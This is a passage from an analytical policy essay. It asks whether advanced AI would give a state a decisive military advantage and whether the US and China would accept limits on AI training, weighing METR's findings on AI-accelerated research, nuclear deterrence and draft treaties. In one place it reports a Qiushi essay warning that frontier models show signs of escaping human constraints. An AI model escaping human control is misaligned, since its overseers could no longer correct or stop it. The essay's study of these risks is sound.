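China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its priorities. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that American rules let them buy, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. A government convinced that the first country to reach advanced AI would dominate the others should want every good chip it could get. Beijing seems to expect a longer competition, in which relying on an American supplier would be a weakness. But Bessent was defending his own government's export policy, and Chinese officials may have other reasons for limiting orders.

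In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. These warnings assume that AI could become enormously powerful. But the essay treats that power as a danger to everyone, and AI that nobody controls would not win a war for the state that built it. Publication in a party journal is also only evidence of which opinions the leadership will tolerate or wants people to hear, not of what China's generals are planning.

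Rendall and coauthors find that Beijing does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. That fits the published strategies and the few chip orders. Beijing could still have a secret program, as the Soviet Union did for biological weapons.

### Russia and France

Vladimir Putin made the boldest statement by any head of state when he told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". That is almost exactly what Bostrom means by a decisive strategic advantage. Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share what it learned.

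Russia's armed forces have bought much more modest tools. Grantland and colleagues found that since the invasion of Ukraine, the forces have concentrated on software for particular battlefield tasks. One program, Glaz, works out map coordinates from drone video, and another, Groza, calculates range and aim for artillery. By 2025 Russia was also collecting battlefield data on a large scale to improve its tactics. Because these tools help soldiers hit targets, Russia would be using them whether or not Putin meant what he said.

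French officials have made a more limited claim, that AI will help win battles, which is the weakest of the three senses of "decisive". In 2019 the armed forces ministry warned that failing to adopt AI would mean losing operational advantage, and the minister called AI an "essential" investment that would guarantee operational superiority. France has since created a defense AI agency and signed agreements with the French company Mistral, partly to avoid depending on other countries.

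It plans to invest €2 billion in defense AI by 2030. It spends more than €5 billion a year on its nuclear forces, which gives some idea of what a government will pay for a weapon it does consider decisive.

### What national security leaders told OpenAI

Public documents rarely record doubts, but people may express them more freely in interviews. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on conversations with senior national security leaders and a few economists. Its acknowledgements name 18 people. Eleven had been government officials, including a national security adviser, a Secretary of the Navy and the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI center. Four helped run the Los Alamos or Sandia national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, and one was OpenAI's chief economist.

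None of those interviewed expressed confidence in predicting how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led the joint AI center, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers. Many experts thought adoption would be the decisive factor, much as Hegseth had written. Richard Danzig, the former Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

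A few went further. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, thought getting there first mattered most. Fitch said that whoever quietly used AI to put fusion power on the grid or build a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". That would be lasting dominance, though gained through the economy rather than a weapon.

One expert complained of a "visceral belief gap", and others said that national leaders were hard to persuade. People who had worked with those leaders would probably not say this if the leaders were already convinced that AI would be decisive.

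The interviews have serious limits as evidence for step 2. Everyone named was American or worked in American institutions, and none was then in a position to accept or refuse a treaty. Pruet and colleagues do not list their questions or count how many people held each opinion. OpenAI also sells AI to the government and chose whom to interview. That would more likely lead the paper to exaggerate AI's importance than to understate it, so its emphasis on uncertainty is fairly credible. Pruet and colleagues treat it as unsettled whether AI could give a decisive advantage, and warn that this uncertainty makes costly preparations look premature.

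### The understanding at Shenzhen

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

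In the Chinese account, reported by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (China Military, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Xinhua did not report any agreement on military decisions. Xi's phrase is broader but vaguer than Bessent's, because it could cover how companies develop AI as well as how armies use it. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

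If Bessent's account is right, the two presidents accepted a limit on how AI is used. It builds on a narrower one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gives up much by accepting these limits, because few presidents or generals want a machine to start a major operation without their approval. The limits are much like the arms control we would expect if step 1 is right.

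The presidents did not agree to limit competition in AI development. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

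The United States and China do not always accept even voluntary rules on use. In February 2026 both declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI, which 35 of the 85 countries at the conference supported. They may simply have preferred a bilateral arrangement to one that many smaller countries had helped write.

Shenzhen shows that the two governments can discuss the use of AI in war while competing to build it. Neither is known to have proposed a limit on training, so Shenzhen did not test whether either would refuse one.

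### Useful, important or decisive

Officials who call AI useful mean that it helps their forces do existing jobs better. Those who call it important usually mean that a military without it would be at a serious disadvantage. Only a few have said or implied that AI could decide a war or a rivalry by itself.

| State | What officials appear to believe | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Important; the 2024 commission and some experts suggest decisive | Good for "important", weak for "decisive" |
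| China | Important, and dangerous if it escapes control | Moderate for "important", very weak for "decisive" |
| Russia | Useful on the battlefield; Putin has called leadership in AI decisive | Fair for "useful"; the claim that it is decisive rests on one speech |
| France | Important for winning battles | Fair for "important"; nothing suggests "decisive" |

The evidence therefore does not establish step 2 for any of these states. It comes closest for the United States, where officials treat falling behind China as unacceptable. But their concern is the danger of China having better AI, and they could hold that concern while supporting a limit that reliably held China back too.

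Step 4 could still be right without step 2. Officials who think AI is important, doubt that it is dangerous and expect their rival to cheat will refuse a limit on training whether or not they think AI could decide a war. The value of toxins was also unknown when Nixon gave them up in 1970, but his advisers expected it to be modest, which hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing now expects of advanced AI.

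## Would advanced AI in fact be decisive?

Few officials have said that AI will decide a war, but new evidence could quickly change their minds. In 1949 Truman's advisers had to judge the hydrogen bomb from physicists' calculations. Anyone judging advanced AI today has somewhat more evidence, because companies already use AI to build better AI and armies have fought with it. People still disagree about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, a question that matters most between the United States and China.

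### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that advanced AI would be decisive in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research and squeeze about a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. A country that was months ahead when this began might soon have AI that was years ahead. It could use that AI to break into enemy networks, invent weapons and run the factories that make them. Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when American-led forces with better sensors and guided weapons routed a large Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He also thought the leading country might be able to find its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so take away its ability to retaliate.

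Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept much of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), although they oppose a race. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, and that a country with a monopoly on it might undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that some analysts think AI could also do this with a missile defense that lets nothing through.

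The argument holds against a nuclear-armed rival only if all of these steps hold. Better AI is of little use in a war if the country can't turn it into weapons in time. Even with those weapons, the country can't safely invade an enemy that can still destroy its cities.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on the first link is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for models the company had not released. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale.

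Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

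METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the current speed-up, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more computation and partly from better algorithms. If each supplies half and computation keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of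 labor, so tripling output takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, which rises to roughly ten after she allows for the easiest discoveries having already been made. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, though such self-reports are weak evidence.

AI that speeds up research could produce better AI, which would speed up research even more. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Anthropic has already doubled its pace without running short of computation for experiments, but a shortage could still slow progress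 later, and the benefits of some new algorithms may only appear in much larger training runs.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that designs its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

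The evidence therefore supports the first link, at least at one leading company. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and is uncertain how far this carries over to the wider world. Designing a weapon that works at sea, or persuading an admiral to buy it, is a less well-specified task.

### How long a lead would last

A faster pace of research does not by itself turn a lead of months into a lead of years. Suppose countries A and B improve their AI at the same pace, with A six months ahead. A's AI then becomes good enough to make A's research ten times as fast. B reaches the same point six months later, and by then A has made as much progress as would have taken five years at the old pace. If B's research speeds up just as much, A stays five years ahead by the old measure, but B still gets each new capability six months after A does.

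A would therefore have about six months to turn each advance into something that settles the rivalry, or to stop B from catching up. A would have longer if B had too few chips to match its speed, and less time if B could copy A's work.

The actual gap between American and Chinese models is probably also a matter of months. In January 2026, Epoch estimated from its index that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

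Other measures suggest the gap has narrowed since. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6 percent worse than American ones in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent. On Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer, the gap shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, according to Stanford figures quoted in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026).

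Nobody can convert these percentages into months, let alone into military strength. The percentages also compare only models that the public can use. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when those models are counted. The published figures may therefore understate the American lead just when it starts to matter.

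China has several ways to catch up without matching American research. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers and reasoning, and so skips much of the expensive early work. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent about $600 using distillation to produce a model that followed instructions well. Distillation requires only access to the stronger model's answers, so limits on chip exports do little to prevent it.

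Companies also publish the trained weights of many models (the numbers set during training), which anyone can download and run. Spies can steal weights that a company keeps secret, and some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any lead short-lived. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The same newsletter reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A capability that only the richest companies can afford this year may soon be cheap.

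Distillation is less useful against a leader that keeps its best models to itself, because outsiders then have no answers to copy. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to do something similar by getting breakthrough models for a period before the public does. A government that forbade any release would have to protect the weights from theft and would lose the sales that now pay for the research. Copying a model also does not provide the chips needed to run millions of copies of it, and Stewart notes that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply.

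The evidence so far suggests that rivals can close a lead in AI within months. But it comes from a period when companies sold almost everything they built and research sped up only modestly, and neither condition is sure to last.

### From better AI to better weapons

The political scientist James Fearon thinks enthusiasts overlook how long it takes to build and adopt anything. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he imagines an AI with a brilliant idea for swarms of drones. People would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage would take thousands of small decisions, and people with different interests would disagree about them. AI may make better suggestions, but Fearon doubts it can remove the disagreements.

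Recent experience with drones suggests that a lead in AI may not be decisive. According to Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ukraine expects to make about ten million drones this year, while a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aims for 300,000 by 2027. The United States has the better AI industry, but Ukraine's front-line units tell manufacturers what works, and the manufacturers change their designs within weeks. China's factories can make 8 to 15 million drones a year. If production matters this much, a lead in AI might only make up for the United States' weakness in manufacturing.

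People who expect a decisive advantage can answer that AI will also run the factories, and that robots will replace the workers who slow them down. Rendall and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody slows AI development. That would transform warfare. But a decade is much longer than a seven-month lead, and existing factories would have to build the first robots.

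Cyber operations are the exception, because an attacker can copy software immediately, without a factory. This may be why officials at the National Security Agency were so reluctant to lose Anthropic's Mythos model. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if its AI could disable an enemy's military communications and repair every flaw in its own. He thinks commanders might become more cautious if both sides could break into each other's systems, because they could not be sure their own weapons would work.

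The American campaign against Iran in early 2026, Operation Epic Fury, shows what existing AI can add in battle. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, to generate and rank targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports about 1,000 such targets in the first 24 hours. The pace of operations was more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

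AI clearly helped the Americans choose targets quickly. We cannot tell from these numbers how many strikes they would have managed without it, or how many of the targets were worth hitting. American air power had also overwhelmed Iraq in 1991, when no such AI existed.

Ferguson thinks the strikes did not give Washington what it wanted. He calls the war an American defeat, and elsewhere a stalemate that amounted to a strategic victory for Iran. Conditions favored the United States, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and much weaker AI. Ferguson thinks the Americans would have done far better with tens of thousands of AI-guided drones a day, so he doesn't conclude that AI is overrated. His account is one writer's opinion, published soon after the fighting, and the models of early 2026 fell well short of advanced AI. Epic Fury is good evidence that AI helps win battles, and some evidence that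 finding targets faster is not enough to settle a war.

The Pentagon's progress since then has been uneven. It missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Like many of the experts OpenAI interviewed, they think wide adoption matters more than having the most advanced version first. An organization that takes a year to adopt a model will struggle to exploit a lead of a few months.

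### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons let a weak country threaten a strong one without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population about 7 percent the size of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it still can't safely invade, and it has failed to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares a war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side can bid by raising the risk of a nuclear exchange. The side that cares more about the outcome may bid higher, even if its army is losing and its opponent has better tanks or even a far richer economy.

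To escape the auction, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives to fire. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of retaliation is still nearly 10 percent.

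The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because a new kind of sensor might reveal them all at once or, through an unnoticed flaw, miss them all. The attacker can't rehearse the whole operation, so no leader could know which to expect. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate the chance of success.

The defender can also make the task harder, even without advanced AI of its own. It can build decoys, keep bombers in the air or move missile submarines to deep inland lakes such as Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. It can also disconnect launch systems from outside networks and give crews printed code tables. Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon cites, argues that some of the calculations needed to find every weapon are too complex for any computer.

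A missile shield would have similar problems. The enemy could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or stop relying on missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and a government could smuggle small nuclear bombs the same way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

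This is a persuasive argument against a reliable disarming strike, but it depends on the defender having time to respond. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more promising against nuclear forces as now deployed. He expects governments to take countermeasures, though how quickly will depend on their politics. A government that didn't know how far ahead its rival was might start too late. Still, dispersing launchers or putting bombers in the air is generally quicker than filling an ocean with sensors, so the defender may not need much warning.

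Fearon also sets aside some possibilities because they would make discussion pointless. For example, he admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals. He argues that no policy could be safe if writers may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Excluding such powers is a sensible rule for a debate, but it is not evidence about what superintelligence could do.

An imperfect strike might also matter, because a leader who expected to lose three cities might take risks that a leader who expected to lose a hundred would not. Fearon thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely even then. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

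The strongest objection is that nuclear weapons are good at preventing the conquest of the country that owns them, but less good at protecting anyone else. The United States and China are most likely to fight over Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. AI could therefore be decisive in the war that the two governments are preparing for, allowing China to win while both countries' nuclear deterrents remained intact. Fearon thinks that better targeting would usually help defenders more, because attackers have to move in the open, and that dispersing American missiles would make them harder to destroy, but he calls this a guess.

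### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until August 1949. If sole possession of a revolutionary weapon brings dominance, the United States should have been dominant during those four years.

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but this mostly did not let it impose its will on its rivals. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. Washington moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. By then the Communists were also winning the civil war in China.

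One reason is that the Americans had few bombs. They had about 13 in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and a large team needed days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not think this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

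The United States also never tried very hard to exploit its monopoly. Truman did not threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless Stalin stopped his atomic program, though a few people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favored such threats. Nobody knows whether an ultimatum would have worked. The bomb may also have discouraged Stalin from going further in Europe, but this is impossible to prove.

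Klaus Fuchs and other spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly early by giving Soviet scientists details of the bomb's design. A lead in AI could be lost the same way, because the essential secrets would fit on a few hard drives.

AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways, some of which make it a more promising route to dominance and others less. AI may help its owner invent better AI, whereas a bomb does not help its owner invent a better bomb. A bomb is also too destructive for most purposes, so a threat to use it in a dispute over Berlin was hard to believe. A country could use AI in smaller ways, such as quietly damaging a rival's computers, and could run many copies of a model as soon as it had the chips.

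On the other hand, the Soviet Union could not destroy American cities in 1948, whereas China and Russia can now. The United States also had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, while in AI it has a rival whose models are probably some months behind. We therefore can't tell from the years 1945 to 1949 whether superintelligence would bring dominance, but they do show that a country can have a monopoly on a weapon and still lack enough weapons, the plans or the will to get its way.

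### Acting on a small chance

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Good at one company, though the size is uncertain |
| The speed-up keeps feeding on itself | Plausible but disputed |
| A lead of months becomes a lasting lead of years | Conjecture; rivals have caught up within months so far |
| AI improves cyber operations and targeting | Good |
| The leader can build war-settling weapons before rivals catch up | Little; slow production and adoption count against it |
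| AI can disarm a nuclear rival | Conjecture, with strong arguments against it |

A government might doubt the claims at the bottom of this table and still worry. Suppose an adviser sees an 80 percent chance that AI research keeps accelerating. If it does, the adviser sees a 50 percent chance that the leader's advantage grows to years and lasts, and if that happens, a 50 percent chance that the leader builds new weapons in time. The adviser gives those weapons only a 10 percent chance of being able to disarm a nuclear power. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 2 percent chance that all four claims hold.

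Governments spend heavily to guard against dangers of that size. France pays for its nuclear forces although it doesn't expect anyone to attack it with nuclear weapons soon. A US president would be unlikely to ignore a one-in-fifty chance that China could disarm the United States. A decisive advantage over Taiwan, or in the world economy, would not require a disarming strike, so the chance of some decisive outcome is higher than 2 percent.

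Leaders may also overestimate the danger. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that they might fear a disarming strike even if engineers could never make one work. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be before advanced AI arrives, when governments must guess what their rivals have.

A small chance of disaster under an agreement, however, is a reason to refuse it only if the chance would be smaller without one. Suppose an open race leaves a 2 percent chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage. If the rival could easily cheat on a treaty while the government complied, the chance might rise to 4 percent, and a cautious government should refuse. If inspectors would probably catch the cheating in time, the chance might fall to half a percent, and the government should sign.

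## Are training limits unlike every earlier restraint?

Even a government that trusted inspectors to catch a cheating rival would have to accept the effects of a limit on AI training on its own armed forces. Step 3 of the argument is that a training limit binding defense programs would make the major powers renounce advanced AI. Researchers and legislators have now proposed such limits in some detail, so we can compare the claim with their proposals.

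### What the proposals would require of armed forces

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft agreement. The institute is a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. A developer planning a run above 10^22 would first have to report it and show inspectors the code and data. The limit on training runs is low, about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

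The draft has no exemption for defense. Each government would promise to obey the limits itself and to enforce them on everyone in its jurisdiction, so they would apply to an air force as well as a start-up. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An American intelligence agency that wanted to train a medium-sized model on intercepted messages would therefore need a Chinese official's permission.

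Governments would also have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a building that inspectors can monitor. They would have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers train more capable models under the same ceiling. Armed forces could keep using the models they already have.

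Scher and colleagues make one concession to military secrecy by suggesting that sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. They expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that somebody verify military and intelligence computers too. They also admit that less intrusive monitoring at some sites could make the agreement look unfair.

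A government could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. As a last resort, members could use sabotage or military force to stop anyone, including another member, from building superintelligence. Each member would have promised in advance not to treat a proportionate attack on it as aggression.

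*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by the institute's leaders. It sets the same ceilings and also has no defense exemption, but it puts a new international agency in charge of inspections. Under Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China must both agree to any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so each could block an inspection of its own bases. Under the book's version, a majority of a 15-country council could order one. A great power would find that harder to accept, but it would have more reason to trust that inspectors could get into its rival's sites.

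Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement with a similar ceiling, signed by the NATO countries and China, and mentions no exception for armed forces. The paper is mainly about how such an agreement should end. Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Finke also assumes that members could not switch off each other's chips, so they would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

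A government that can leave the agreement in four months with its chips intact has only suspended its program. If it has to dismantle its chips in order to leave, it has come much closer to giving the program up.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is an American bill, so it would not restrain China. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. The department would have to seek international agreements to do the same, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

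Bernie Sanders' "superintelligence" bill goes further than a limit on training. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six warning traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

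It is less clear whether this would bind the Pentagon. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, Sanders and Casar apply the ban to any "person or entity". American courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law excludes the federal government unless Congress shows otherwise. But the Pentagon gets its most advanced models from companies, so a ban on companies would cut off its supply unless the law exempted government work. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it.

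### Test bans, blinding lasers and germ weapons

A nuclear test ban is the closest match to a training limit, because it restricts a step in developing weapons, not the finished weapons. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses also restricted some development. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues cite that cap as a model for a numerical limit on training.

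The test bans came late, though. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to a partial ban in 1963, all three had working hydrogen bombs and could go on testing underground, where the United States alone held hundreds more tests. France and China had not yet built hydrogen bombs, and they refused to sign. France finished its last series of tests in January 1996 and China held its last test that July, before a ban on all nuclear tests opened for signature in September. Great powers seem to accept a ban on testing once they have learned what they wanted to know, but a training limit would have to stop them before then.

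Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, when the weapons were just emerging. Scher and colleagues cite the ban as a precedent for heading off a dangerous technology. But the passage they quote prohibits only using and transferring the lasers, so an army may still design, build and store them.

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with a problem closer to AI's, because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines. It lets members hold germs of types and in quantities that they can justify for peaceful or protective work, so the ban hinders medicine very little. A ceiling on computation applies regardless of purpose, so it would stop a general model that someone hoped to use for finding drugs as well as one meant for planning air raids, unless officials granted an exception. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical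 technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

Civilians would therefore give up much more than in any of these cases. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and sacrificing America's technological lead. The 1987 Montreal Protocol also restricted profitable civilian products, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but manufacturers could develop replacements for most of them. Existing models and smaller new ones could partly replace advanced AI, but nobody knows how well.

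Great powers have let foreign inspectors into secret sites, usually for a narrow purpose. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors were stationed at the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. They weighed trucks and sometimes x-rayed them, but could not enter the factories. A later treaty on long-range missiles led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. From 1990 American and Soviet scientists could measure the larger explosions at each other's test sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches more than 700 nuclear facilities with some 1,400 cameras, but mostly in countries that have promised not to make bombs. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programs to the agency.

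Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them during a visit, but to check a limit on AI training, they would need to know how the chips were used all year.

| Agreement | What it limits | Did the capability exist? | Substitute | Civilian cost | Access to secret sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test bans, 1963 and 1974 | A step in developing bombs | Yes | Underground or smaller tests | Small | None at first; test sites from 1990 |
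| Biological weapons, 1972 | A weapon | Yes | Nuclear weapons, for some | Small | None |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer of a weapon | Just emerging | Dazzling lasers, ordinary weapons | Almost none | None |
| Training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft | A general-purpose input | Not yet, for superintelligence | Existing and smaller models | Very large | Continuous monitoring |

### How much detection is enough?

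The more a state could gain by cheating, the better inspectors have to be. Suppose a state has signed an agreement and is deciding whether to break it. Let R be what it gets from restraint, T what it gets by cheating successfully, C what it gets if inspectors catch it, and q the chance that they do. It will comply if

R ≥ (1 − q)T + qC,

which means that the chance of detection must satisfy

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − C).

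Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint is worth 10 to a state and getting caught cheating is worth 5. If successful cheating is worth 12, as it might be with a marginal weapon, a 29 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If successful cheating is worth 100 because the weapon is decisive, the chance of detection has to be 95 percent.

Suppose the honest state gets 10 if the agreement works, 6 from an open race, and L if its rival cheats undetected. It should sign only if the chance of undetected cheating is no more than 4 / (10 − L). That limit is 67 percent for a marginal weapon, where L is 4, but only 3.6 percent for a decisive one, where L is −100. With the decisive weapon, if the state thinks its rival has an even chance of trying to cheat, inspectors would have to stop about 93 attempts in 100 to keep the risk that low.

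This helps explain why governments accepted a biological weapons treaty that had no inspectors, and why McMahon would not accept a mere written promise about the hydrogen bomb. It also suggests how leaders might see a limit on AI. Roll Call reports that President Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" in the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He uses "superintelligence" loosely, but a president who believed the statement literally would put T very high and L very low.

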